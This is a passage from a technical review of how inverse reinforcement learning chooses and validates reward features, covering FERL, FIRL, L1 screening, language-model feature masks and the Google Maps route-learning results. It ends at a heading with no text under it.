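Gonon and Billard never fitted the model without the new feature, collision anticipation, so the prediction errors don't show how much of this success is due to it. The fitted weights suggest that it matters. With each feature scaled by its typical size, collision anticipation got about 7 times the weight of distance in one version and about 20 times in the other. But its weight became negligible when they smoothed the recorded trajectories too little, so pruning features by weight could have removed the paper's main contribution.

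They also tested one version on a robotic wheelchair in a busy campus corridor. In four of five trials, it covered the full distance of about 15 m. In the fifth, it tried to pass between two people who were standing too close together, and a supervisor had to stop it. Gonon and Billard blame several things, including errors in the wheelchair's estimate of its own rotation and the assumption that pedestrians will cooperate. The formula probably contributed too, because τ is distance divided by closing speed, so 1/τ² falls to a quarter when the speed halves, and a slow approach to someone standing still incurs little penalty. They list a stronger penalty for contact at low speed among their improvements, which is step 5 of the usual procedure.

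Crowd research in 2025 relied less on hand-written formulas. In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that no set of rules can cover every interaction between people, robots and their surroundings. They learn a reward map from people's trajectories and the geometry of the scene. With such a map, the engineer doesn't have to choose between distance and time to collision, because a network can in principle compute either from trajectories. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2025) infer the rewards of people who react to one another in real crowds.

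### Teaching a robot arm a missing feature

In manipulation, Bobu and colleagues developed Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which lets a person demonstrate the feature itself. For example, a person might push a robot arm away when it carries a cup over their laptop. The robot uses the method from the previous section to estimate its confidence that its existing features can explain the push. If that confidence is below a threshold, the robot asks for demonstrations of the missing feature, called "feature traces".

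To give a trace, the person moves the arm from a state where the feature is high to one where it is low, such as from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. The person doesn't have to assign numbers to the states, but each state should have a higher feature value than every later one. A trace with 31 states, the average in the experiments, yields 465 ordered pairs, and ten of them yield 4,650.

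A small neural network f then learns the feature from these pairs. For an earlier state s and a later state s′, the model is

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(f(s)) / (exp(f(s)) + exp(f(s′))),

and training makes the observed order as probable as possible. A second term in the training objective pushes all starting states toward the same high value and all end states toward the same low value. The person can override this for a trace that starts or ends partway. The robot adds the finished feature to its list with a weight of zero, goes back to the original push, updates the weight, and plans a new trajectory.

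Bobu and colleagues tested this on six features, with traces from people who knew the algorithm. Four traces were enough for simple features, such as height above the table. A feature that penalized passing between two objects needed many more. The robot's raw state held 27 position coordinates plus the orientation of its hand, and training on both together worked badly because of accidental correlations. They therefore trained each feature on either positions or orientation, so a human still decided what each feature could depend on.

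### Does teaching features beat learning everything at once?

The experiments compared FERL with a deep version of maximum-entropy IRL, in which a neural network learns the reward directly from the raw state. In the first set of tasks, the robot already had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third. The deep network also received the two known features and up to ten full demonstrations. FERL received up to ten traces, which were about half as long as the demonstrations.

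FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data. Its trajectories also scored better under the true reward when Bobu and colleagues had the robot plan between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. The deep network did not improve steadily with more demonstrations, and its results varied a lot depending on which demonstrations it got.

In a harder set of tasks, the robot started with no features, and the true reward contained one, two or three. FERL got 10 traces for each feature and one to three demonstrations, while the deep network got 10 to 30 demonstrations. The two methods produced about equally good plans when the reward had one simple feature, but FERL did better when it had two or three features.

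These tests are broader than most in this area because they cover arm positions and start and goal points far from the training data. But they favor FERL because the true reward was always a weighted sum of a few features, a form that FERL assumes but the deep network has to learn. If the owner's real preference were more complex, the gap between the two methods might shrink.

The results were less clear when novices taught the features. Because the pandemic ruled out using the real robot, twelve people with technical backgrounds taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were worse than the experts' on average, though not significantly, and far better than random ones. A novice's feature still led to a better reward than the deep network's when the robot lacked only one feature, but not when the robot had to build the whole reward from novices' features.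 In both cases the deep network had expert demonstrations from the real arm, which put FERL at a disadvantage, and Bobu and colleagues expect better results from traces on a physical robot.

The participants also knew what to teach, because the researchers had described each feature to them. Bobu and colleagues leave open whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, and doubt that anyone would know how to give a trace for something as abstract as comfort.

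## Can an algorithm pick the features from a long candidate list?

An algorithm can do this to some extent. In an afternoon, an engineer can list everything a robot records, plus products and other combinations of those numbers, and a list this long is less likely to omit something the demonstrator cares about. But most of its entries will be surplus features, which can pick up weight by chance in a small data set. A selection algorithm has to remove these without removing features that matter.

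### Building combinations of simple features

Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2010) proposed FIRL, an algorithm that builds its own features by joining simple components into logical conjunctions. In driving, for example, it might join "the car is in the right lane" and "the speed is 4". Like a product of features, a conjunction lets the reward for a given speed depend on the lane.

FIRL alternates between two steps:

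1. Find a reward for every state that makes the demonstrated actions optimal, while staying as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features.
2. Fit a regression tree to those rewards. The tree splits the states by one component at a time (right lane or not, then speed 4 or not) until the states in each branch have similar rewards. Each final branch is a conjunction and becomes a feature for the next round.

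A component that doesn't help to separate high rewards from low ones never enters the tree, so FIRL leaves it out.

The project page for *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares FIRL with other methods on a simulated highway. A "lawful" expert never speeds in the right lane, and an "outlaw" expert speeds except near police cars. MMP (maximum margin planning) learns a weighted sum of the given features, and MMPBoost adds classifiers built from them. These are the results for the lawful expert:

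| Method | Wrong actions | Distance from expert's feature expectation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

In videos of each policy on a new stretch of highway, MMP and standard MMPBoost, with all the irrelevant components on the list, drive a short distance and then slow to speed 1. The version of MMPBoost that starts from one speed feature matches the expert's average speed exactly, but it sometimes speeds in the right lane, which the expert never does. It also had an advantage, because the researchers chose its starting feature knowing that the other algorithms got that speed wrong.

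FIRL clearly did best here, but the test suited it because "no speeding in the right lane" is a conjunction of components on the list, and the new stretch of road had the same kinds of lanes and vehicles. A preference that changes gradually, such as wanting more distance at higher speeds, would take many conjunctions to approximate. Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the conjunctions with a nonlinear function. Their method also learns how relevant each feature is.

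### Penalizing the weights

Statisticians often shorten a list with an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of every weight. In maximum-entropy IRL, the objective becomes

maximize: average log P(τ | w) − λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_K|),

where K is the number of candidates and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

An L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the fitting loss, sets many weights to exactly zero. Without the penalty, the fit ends when the model's average for each feature matches the demonstrators'. With it, a feature's weight stays at zero unless the gap between the two averages would otherwise exceed λ. The features that remain keep a gap of exactly λ, so their weights end up too small, and an engineer may want to refit them without the penalty. Units also affect the selection, since measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres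 makes its weight a hundred times smaller and nearly exempts it from the penalty.

Kim and Pineau used an L1 penalty for a robot that moves among pedestrians. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) adds a squared penalty, but applies both penalties to the change in the weights at each learning step, so the weights of the most important features change first instead of all the weights changing at once. This makes learning steadier but doesn't guarantee a short list of features, because small changes to many weights can accumulate.

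An L1 penalty helps little with correlated features. In the station where the crowd always gathers around the food stall, the data determine only the sum of the two weights, −2. The L1 penalty rules out weights of +5 and −7, for which it is 12λ. But it is 2λ for −2 and 0, 0 and −2, and −1 and −1, so the choice between them depends on an irrelevant detail. If the stall detector outputs 1.1 where the crowd detector outputs 1, the stall needs a weight of only −1.8, so it gets all the weight. The robot then avoids food stalls and walks through crowds. A penalty on the squared weights would do better by splitting the weight evenly, but half of it would still be on the stall.

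### Finding the smallest set of features without a list

The method in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) doesn't need a candidate list. It applies to rewards that change over time, as for an agent that explores, gets thirsty and heads for water, then goes home. The method searches the many rewards compatible with the expert's policy for the one that needs the fewest features.

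One approach is to write the reward at each time step as one column of a matrix. If every column is a weighted sum of the same K features, the matrix has rank at most K, so the goal is to find a compatible reward whose matrix has the lowest rank. Minimizing rank is computationally hard, so the method instead minimizes the sum of the matrix's singular values, which stands in for rank much as the L1 penalty stands in for the number of nonzero weights.

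In a 5×5 grid, the method recovered the two true features, being at home and being at the water. Shehab and colleagues then optimized policies for the learned reward in two changed grids, one with barriers and one with cells that are hard to leave. They scored each policy by the log-likelihood it assigned to trajectories of an agent with the true reward.

| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
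|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the lowest-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL with the true features | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The method in the last row had the correct features but still did worse than an agent that kept its old policy. Its weights were constant while the true ones varied over time, so no choice of features could have made its reward class large enough.

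The learned rewards in this table came from the expert's exact policy, which nobody has in practice. In a related experiment, Shehab and colleagues looked for the reward that changes as few times as possible. They needed eight million trajectories to find all five changes reliably, and with 200,000 they found about one. The rank method also requires the weights to vary. If the reward stays constant, all the columns are identical, so the rank is one and the only "feature" is the reward itself.

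### Screening candidates before fitting

Most IRL algorithms have to solve a planning or reinforcement learning problem again each time the weights change, so trying many feature sets is slow. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the features before fitting any reward:

1. List every state variable and every product of two, including squares. CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, has four state variables and therefore 14 candidates.
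2. Estimate how common each state is by kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every recorded state and averages the curves.
3. Add the log-probabilities of all the states in a trajectory to get the trajectory's log-probability.
4. Total each candidate along each trajectory, and compute its correlation r with the log-probabilities over all n trajectories. The F-statistic is (n − 2)r² / (1 − r²).
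5. Keep the candidates with the highest F-statistics and fit their weights by maximum-entropy IRL.

A policy that matches the expert's average on all the quadratic terms also matches the mean and covariance of the expert's states. Step 4 relies on the maximum-entropy model, where log P(τ) = w · f(τ) − log Z. If Z is the same for every trajectory, the features in the reward should predict the log-probability.

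Baimukashev and colleagues trained a policy on each learned reward and scored the policy by the true reward, averaged over ten runs. The Acrobot task is to swing a two-link arm above a certain height, and the Pendulum task is to swing a pendulum up and keep it upright.

| Features | CartPole | Acrobot | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | 8 | −500 | −468 |
| Random subset | 8 | −500 | −847 |
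| Hand-picked | 93 | −500 | −214 |
| All candidates | 115 | −132 | −221 |
| Selected subset | 455 | −135 | −217 |
| None (trained on the true reward) | 500 | −74 | −157 |

Selecting features made a large difference only on CartPole, where Baimukashev and colleagues suspect that noise or spurious correlations in the full list hurt performance. On the other two tasks, using all the candidate features worked about as well as using the selected subset. But policies learned with the subset visited states more like the expert's, as measured by the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far one distribution has to move to become the other).

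CartPole's true reward is a constant +1 for every step the pole stays up. The 14 candidates don't include a constant, so the selected features aren't the ones in the true reward, even though they led to a score of 455 points. Acrobot's true reward is also a constant, −1 per step until the arm reaches its target. But the full candidate list can express that constant, because Acrobot's standard state includes the sine and cosine of each joint angle, whose squares add up to one. This may be part of why using all the candidates worked there. In all three tasks, the policies ran in the same environment as the expert, so the scores don't show how well the rewards would work in other environments.

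### How screening can discard the wrong feature

The F-statistic scores each candidate separately, and this can go badly wrong. In the original station example, the person's reward is −1 per 10 m of detour and −2 for passing the crowd. Suppose the density estimate is perfect and every trip gets its exact log-probability, given the two routes available:

| Trip | Share of trips | Log-probability |
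|---|---|---|
| Takes a 10 m detour | 36.5% | −0.31 |
| Passes the crowd to avoid a 10 m detour | 13.5% | −1.31 |
| Takes a 30 m detour | 13.5% | −1.31 |
| Passes the crowd to avoid a 30 m detour | 36.5% | −0.31 |

Trips past the crowd and trips around it have the same average log-probability, −0.58. The correlation between the crowd feature and log-probability is therefore zero, so the screening drops the feature, even though it has the largest weight in the true reward. Detour length has a correlation of −0.45 and stays on the list. The robot ends up with the length-only reward and walks through the crowd.

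This happens because Z varies between trips. It is larger when the detour is short, because the person then has a better option. Baimukashev and colleagues' recordings began from random states, which also changes Z. A regression on both features at once would have kept the crowd feature here, with a coefficient of −0.77 against −0.50 for length, but an ordinary joint regression has no unique solution when there are more candidates than trajectories.

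The log-probabilities come from multiplying the probabilities of separate states, which treats the states as independent, so shuffling a recording's moments doesn't change its probability. An expert may also often be in a state without wanting to be. If a driver spends much of every trip at red lights, many of the recorded states show a stationary car, so trips with more waiting get higher probabilities and waiting time gets a high score. The later IRL fit can still give waiting a sensible weight, so the main harm is a wasted place on the feature list. Rules that the expert never breaks are a worse problem. If no demonstration passes within a metre of a child, a feature that counts such passes is always zero and can't correlate with anything.

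### Screening for walking robots

Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, fixed some of this. They estimate the joint density of consecutive states, so that the order of a recording matters:

log P(τ) = log P(s₁) + Σ [log P(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) − log P(sₜ)].

The method also adds trajectories from a barely trained policy and gives each a log-probability drawn at random from the range of the expert's lowest tenth. This should help with the rule the expert never breaks, because a barely trained policy will sometimes break it. The candidates now include products of three state variables, which brings the total to 1,139 for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state variables. The method keeps 10 to 20 features per robot.

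| Features | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | 1,222 | 1,157 | 4,923 | 1,681 |
| Hand-picked | 975 | 1,233 | 4,991 | 1,095 |
| Selected subset | 2,110 | 3,108 | 5,514 | 2,236 |
| None (trained on the true reward) | 2,901 | 4,242 | 6,806 | 1,970 |

The gains on Hopper and Walker2d are large. On Ant, the scores vary by about 1,000 points between runs, so the lead over plain state variables could be due to chance. The selected features also beat two adversarial methods that use a neural network with 609 parameters as the reward. One of them, AIRL, came close on HalfCheetah with a score of 5,264. The table has no row for a reward that uses all the candidate features, which was the most informative comparison in the earlier paper.

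A person can read and edit a short reward. For example, the HalfCheetah reward has 12 terms, with the largest weight on forward speed. Doubling that weight raised the robot's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09. The learned reward also correlated at 0.78 with the true one, but only on the expert's trajectories, which provide little evidence of what a policy might find when it optimizes the learned reward.

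I am less sure about the density estimate.

Ant has 27 state variables, so the joint density of two consecutive states has 54 dimensions, and 150 trajectories cover that space very sparsely.

### Language models that mask or write features

If the crowd and the stall always appear together, no statistic computed from the recordings can separate them, but a sentence such as "keep away from the crowd" can. Language models make it practical to use such sentences.

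In *Masked IRL*, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a person, a laptop and a table. The state has 19 numbers, mostly positions and orientations. GPT-4o reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). The simplest way to use this mask is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. *Masked IRL* instead adds a penalty to the training objective:

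λ Σ (1 − mⱼ) |R(state with noise added to number j) − R(state)|.

So the reward network learns to ignore numbers marked irrelevant, but it can still use one if the demonstrations provide strong enough evidence that it matters.

This matters because the masks contain errors. With clear instructions, the model marked every relevant number, but 21% of the numbers it marked were irrelevant, which is like a feature list with some surplus features and no missing ones. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", 47% of the marked numbers were irrelevant, and the model missed 9% of the relevant ones. A second model, GPT-5, then compared the demonstration with the shortest path to guess what the person meant. That cut the irrelevant share to 30% but did not reduce the share of relevant numbers missed, which was 12%.

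In simulation, the same network without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach comparable performance. Setting numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's, especially with more demonstrations, because additional data cannot recover a deleted number. On recordings from a real arm, each learned reward was used to select the highest-scoring trajectory from a fixed set. The penalty with GPT-4o's masks reduced the loss in true reward by 45% compared with no masks, and perfect masks reduced it by 59%.

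*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the whole reward, including its features, as a Python program. The model is given states from expert and random trajectories and writes several programs meant to score the expert states higher. An evolutionary search keeps the programs that best separate expert from random states, then prompts the model to improve them using examples of states they score incorrectly. For simulated walking robots, the researchers also trained a policy on the best program and added its trajectories to the negative examples, repeating this up to ten times so that the reward was also tested on states produced by optimizing it.

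With GPT-4o, GRACE slightly outscored GAIL, an adversarial method given 200 expert trajectories, on three of the four robots. On Humanoid, which has the largest state, GRACE scored 5,809 against GAIL's 6,521. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models struggle to reason about long arrays of numbers.

They also tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of small mazes with tasks such as going to a red ball. Eight expert trajectories per task were enough to produce programs that scored all held-out expert states above the negative ones on all 20 tasks. A policy trained on a single reward for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward. But on one task, which the researchers invented so that the language model could not have seen it before, the policy succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the true reward. The program may have rewarded the wrong thing,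 or rewarded the right thing too rarely for the policy to learn from. Perfect accuracy on held-out states is possible in either case. On another task, a policy trained on a correct reward did poorly until the language model rewrote the reward to include partial progress.

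## What does the likelihood of held-out demonstrations tell, and how should the data be split?

If a reward captures what people care about, it should help predict what they do on trips that weren't used to fit it. Held-out likelihood measures how well it predicts those trips, using only recordings the engineer already has.

### Scoring a sequence of feature sets

The standard procedure is cross-validation:

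1. Arrange the candidate feature sets in a nested sequence, so that each set contains the previous one plus one more feature or group of features.
2. Split the demonstrations into, say, five folds.
3. Fit the weights of each feature set on four folds, then compute the log-probability that the fitted model gives to every decision in the fifth. Repeat until each fold has had its turn.
4. Divide by the number of decisions to get a score in nats per decision, and compare it with chance. With five equally likely actions, chance is −ln 5, or −1.61.
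5. Compute the standard error of each score, which is the standard deviation across the five folds divided by √5.
6. Find the set with the highest score, then choose the smallest set that scores within one standard error of it.

An improvement of 0.1 nats per decision raises the typical probability of a decision by about 10%. Over 100 decisions, that makes the recorded behavior 22,000 times more probable.

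Step 6 matters because surplus features barely lower the score. If the reward class already contains the true reward, each extra weight lowers the score on new data by about 1/(2n) nats per decision, where n is the number of independent decisions in the training data. With 100 trips, the drop is 0.005 nats, which noise easily hides.

The rule can drop a feature that matters when data are scarce. In the station example, adding the crowd feature to a length-only reward raises the expected score from −0.67 to −0.58. With 100 trips the standard error is about 0.04, so the rule keeps the crowd feature. With 20 trips it is about 0.10, so the length-only reward falls within one standard error of the best score. The rule then selects that reward, and the robot walks through crowds. An engineer who worries more about omitting a needed feature than including an unneeded one may do better to choose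 the highest-scoring set.

Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed nearly this procedure outside IRL in *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*. They modeled how people change their opinions after hearing other people's, adding one mechanism at a time. They used the one-standard-error rule only to decide how smooth a response curve should be, and otherwise chose the model with the highest score. One result that also matters for reward features is that, on data from the social network VKontakte, no form of social influence beat a baseline of random drift by more than 0.001 nats per opinion change. Without that baseline, someone could have spent a long time ranking the models without noticing that none of them was useful.

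The other result is that the order of the sequence can affect how much an addition appears to help. In one synthetic data set, people ignored half of the opinions they heard. A curved response to other opinions beat a straight-line response by only 0.019 nats before the model allowed for this, and by 0.114 nats afterwards. A reward feature can likewise look worthless because another feature is missing, so it is worth running the sequence in more than one order.

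### What to hold out

A car doing 50 km/h in the left lane will almost certainly be doing about the same a tenth of a second later, so if an engineer assigns time steps to folds at random, most test steps have a near-copy in the training data. Ramon-Vigo and colleagues' random split of one-second averages had this problem. A linear reward with five weights can't exploit these copies much, but a large neural network can memorize them, so a random split favors larger reward classes.

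Splitting by random time steps also makes the standard error too small, because twenty drives of 200 decisions each provide far fewer than 4,000 independent observations. Keeping each drive in a single fold largely fixes both problems, unless the drives are related. If one person recorded ten of the twenty drives, that person's habits still appear in both the training and held-out data.

| Held out | What is new in the test | What the training data still share |
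|---|---|---|
| Time steps | Almost nothing | The rest of the same trajectory |
| Trajectories | The trip | People, place and season |
| People | Personal habits | Place and season |
| Places | Layout and local customs | Season and type of task |
| Seasons | Weather, light and traffic | Place, and often people |

The right row depends on where the reward will be used. For a car that learns its owner's style, new trips by the same owner are a fair test. A robot that will be sold in other countries needs to be tested on held-out places. Holding out seasons matters most where they change the available options, as they do for ships in Arctic ice.

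Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted rewards to people's behavior in two simulated tasks, crossing a street on foot and overtaking on a highway. They held out 8 of 40 street maps and 4 of 22 traffic scenarios, chosen before any evaluation. The same participants appear in the training and test data, so the scores measure performance on new scenes but not on new people. Thompson and colleagues instead tested on new people by keeping all of a person's opinion changes in one fold.

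Kim and colleagues also set aside a random 20% of the moments in the training episodes to decide how long to train one part of their model. This split leaks, but they measured the final scores on the untouched maps and scenarios. The leak could therefore lead to a poor choice of training length without inflating the reported results. Anyone who uses cross-validation to pick a feature set needs a similar final test set, because the best-scoring feature set owes its score partly to luck.

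### The sum that nobody can compute

In the maximum-entropy model, a held-out trajectory scores w · f(τ) − log Z(w), so an error in Z goes straight into the score. On a road network, a program can compute Z exactly. Write Z(s) for the sum over all routes from road segment s to the destination. Then

log Z(s) = log Σ exp(r(s, s′) + log Z(s′)),

where the sum runs over the segments s′ that a driver can turn into, r is the reward for that move, and log Z is zero at the destination. Repeating this calculation until the values settle covers every route without listing any. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, counts this among the main strengths of such recursive models.

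The sum over every route includes routes that circle the same block any number of times. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) proved that this sum is finite only if the probability of longer routes falls faster than their number grows. In their training runs, the loss jumped when the rewards came close to zero.

Continuous trajectories, such as a car's exact path, usually rule out this calculation. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, call estimating Z the main computational challenge of maximum-entropy IRL in large or continuous domains. One way around it is to sum over a limited set of generated candidates, as in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement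 Learning* (2020). Another, which *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, is to draw M trajectories from a separate policy q and estimate

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(w · f(τᵢ)) / q(τᵢ).

Either way, the score depends on the sampled candidates. Suppose a driver's trajectory has a total reward of −2 and the normalizing sum covers it and ten candidates. If the candidates are clumsy swerves worth −6 each, the driver's log-probability is −0.17. With the same reward function and driver but sensible alternatives worth −2 each, it is −2.40. The log-probability expected by chance also falls as the number of candidates grows, reaching −8.3 with the 4,000 that Rosbach and colleagues generated per planning cycle.

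The second method has a subtler bias. Even if the estimate of Z is right on average, its logarithm is too low on average because the logarithm is concave, so held-out scores come out too high. This probably inflates the scores of large reward classes most, because they have more freedom to give high rewards to trajectories missing from the sample.

To compare feature sets fairly, all of them must be evaluated on the same candidates for each held-out situation, generated before any fitting. Doubling the number of candidates shows whether the ranking of feature sets is stable. The candidates must also be varied enough to include what demonstrators actually do. Barnes and colleagues considered learning to rank the roughly five routes that Google Maps offered, but rejected the idea because the driver's actual route was often not among them.

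Some measures avoid Z by comparing the model's single best route with the real one. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the percentage of the predicted route's length that matches the driver's route. However, such measures don't account for how much probability the model assigned to its predicted route.

### The planner affects the score too

A held-out score depends on both the reward and an assumption about how people turn rewards into behavior. Kim and colleagues compared standard AIRL, which assumes that people plan over the whole future, with their own version, which combines several planners with limited foresight. For the street crossing, the planners look 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead. As a reference, they included behavior cloning, which predicts actions directly without learning a reward.

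| Model | Crossing: nats per decision | Crossing: correct actions | Highway: nats per decision | Highway: correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | −1.61 | 20% | −1.61 | 20% |
| Standard AIRL | −15.67 | 55% | −4.42 | 63% |
| Limited foresight | −1.58 | 65% | −1.51 | 72% |
| Behavior cloning | −0.95 | 69% | −0.62 | 79% |

Standard AIRL predicted more than half of the pedestrians' actions correctly, but its likelihood was still far below chance because it nearly always gave almost all the probability to one action. Each wrong prediction must have lowered the log-likelihood by about 35 nats on average, which corresponds to giving the pedestrian's actual action a probability below one in a quadrillion.

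But the two versions of AIRL had learned similar rewards. On the crossing task, their rewards correlated at about 0.75, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for repeated runs of the same method. Looking for missing features because of the −15.67 would therefore probably have been wasted effort.

### Cross-validating the planning horizon

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used cross-validation to choose how far ahead the modeled expert plans. They did not vary the feature list, but their work is relevant because a longer horizon, like a longer feature list, lets a model express more kinds of behavior.

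They set the horizon with a discount factor γ, so that a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times its full value. This corresponds to planning about H = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Let H₀ be the expert's true horizon and H the one used for learning. The loss is the largest gap, over all states, between the true value of the expert's policy and that of the learned policy. Their bound, rewritten in terms of H, is

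loss ≤ R_max × [2H² √(ln(|S| |Π| / δ) / 2N) + (H₀ − H)].

R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, N is the number of demonstrated decisions, and |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at horizon H. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ.

The first term is the error from learning a reward from too little data. As H increases, this term grows both through H² and because |Π| grows. When only the next reward counts, the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward, so once those actions are fixed, there is only one optimal policy. In a world with 100 states and nine actions, built for the proof, the number of possible optimal policies approaches 10⁹¹ as γ nears 1. The second term is the error from planning less far ahead than the expert, and it falls steadily to zero at H = H₀.

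If the square root had a fixed value c, the sum would be smallest at H = 1/(4c). With little data, c is large, so the best horizon is short. Since c shrinks like 1/√N, four times as much data doubles the best horizon.

The experiments are better evidence than the bound, which is a weak guarantee. With 100 demonstrated decisions in a 100-state grid, the bound can't fall below about 99 R_max at 95% confidence, and the worst possible loss is 100 R_max. The proof also doesn't match the theorem, which has N in the denominator. The derivation in the appendix ends with √(N/2), which would make the bound grow with more data.

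Xu and colleagues tested two IRL algorithms on four kinds of grid, with ten random grids of each kind:

- **Gridworld-simple:** 100 cells, four of them goals worth +1.
- **Gridworld-hard:** 225 cells and six goals.
- **Objectworld-linear:** 100 cells and ten colored objects, where an object's cell is worth +3 or +1 depending on its outer color.
- **Objectworld-nonlinear:** the same layout, but the reward depends on the distances to both colors in combination.

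For each grid, they split the demonstrated decisions 80/20, learned a reward at each of 20 horizons, and kept the horizon with the fewest wrong actions on the held-out 20%. On all four tasks and with every amount of data, the best horizon was shorter than the true one. With limited data, the error curves were generally U-shaped. Cross-validation chose horizons that did almost as well as the best possible choice and clearly better than the true horizon.

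As data increased, the best horizon first dropped sharply and then rose, a pattern that does not follow from the bound. Xu and colleagues explain that with very few demonstrations, a long horizon helps fill in the many states the demonstrations never reached.

The split assigned decisions individually, so the same state could appear in both the training and held-out sets. That seems to have done little harm here, because the final comparison covered every state in the grid. For the maximum-entropy algorithm, Xu and colleagues also generated new demonstrations for each horizon and kept the total number of steps the same, so a 5-step horizon got four times as many starting points as a 20-step one. Some of the advantage of short horizons may come from the greater variety of starting points.

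The U-shape carries over to features. A model that is too simple misses real preferences, one that is too flexible fits chance patterns, and held-out data can be used to find a good compromise. But choosing features is harder than choosing a horizon. The horizon is a single parameter, and 20 values cover it well, whereas 20 candidate features form over a million subsets, so some subset will fit the held-out data by luck. Testing only a nested sequence of subsets keeps the number of comparisons small.

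### One weight for every road

Barnes and colleagues ran the largest test of reward classes so far on Google Maps, using a road network of 200 million states and 110 million training routes. Each segment's features included its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type. They compared three reward classes: a weighted sum of the features, a neural network over them, and a separate parameter for every road segment with an L1 penalty. The table shows results for nine cities. A prediction counts as correct only if the model's best route matches the driver's exactly.

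| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Cars: correct | Two-wheelers: correct | Cars: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | none | 40.3% | 45.1% | n/a |
| Fastest route plus hand-tuned penalties | n/a | 42.7% | 44.8% | n/a |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% | −3.93 |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% | −3.59 |
| One parameter per segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% | −26.75 |
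| Neural network plus one per segment | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% | −2.88 |

With 360,000 test routes, the standard error of a difference in accuracy is about 0.1 percentage points, so the gaps between the learned rewards for cars are not noise. Replacing the weighted sum of the listed features with a neural network on the same features raised accuracy by 0.8 points, while giving every road segment its own parameter raised it by 3.8. This suggests that drivers respond to things about particular roads that the listed features don't measure.

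The third learned reward, the per-segment one, beats the linear reward on accuracy but has a very poor likelihood. Accuracy depends only on which route ranks first, while likelihood also depends on the scale of the rewards. Training can adjust the linear reward's scale by changing a few weights. Rescaling the per-segment reward would mean changing millions of parameters, each of them penalized, so its predictions probably stayed overconfident. Adding the neural network fixed the problem.

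Barnes and colleagues looked at the road segments with the largest individual parameters and found errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked the best route as private property because of a large gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour down a narrow street. According to Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, the gate is almost never closed and drivers regularly used that road. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which canceled the mistaken penalty. In Spokane, it learned a large negative reward for a road that the map wrongly marked as drivable.

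A per-segment reward can't transfer to a new city. In this study, every per-segment parameter starts at zero, on top of the hand-tuned baseline, so in a city without training data the reward would be the baseline alone. That baseline got 42.7% of car routes right in these nine cities, less than the linear reward. A map correction in Nottingham doesn't help with gates in Nairobi, whereas a feature such as "gate that is usually open" could apply in both.

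The reported test could not detect this weakness because Barnes and colleagues split two weeks of trips by date, so they tested on the same cities a few days later. That is the right test for a service that keeps collecting data everywhere it operates, and the worldwide model raised accuracy for cars on it from 42.8% to 49.6%. But it does not measure accuracy in new cities. When Barnes and colleagues applied the rewards from one region to another, accuracy dropped, and they concluded that even the rewards without per-segment parameters would perform worse if trained in one region and deployed worldwide.

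### Using held-out scores to find missing features

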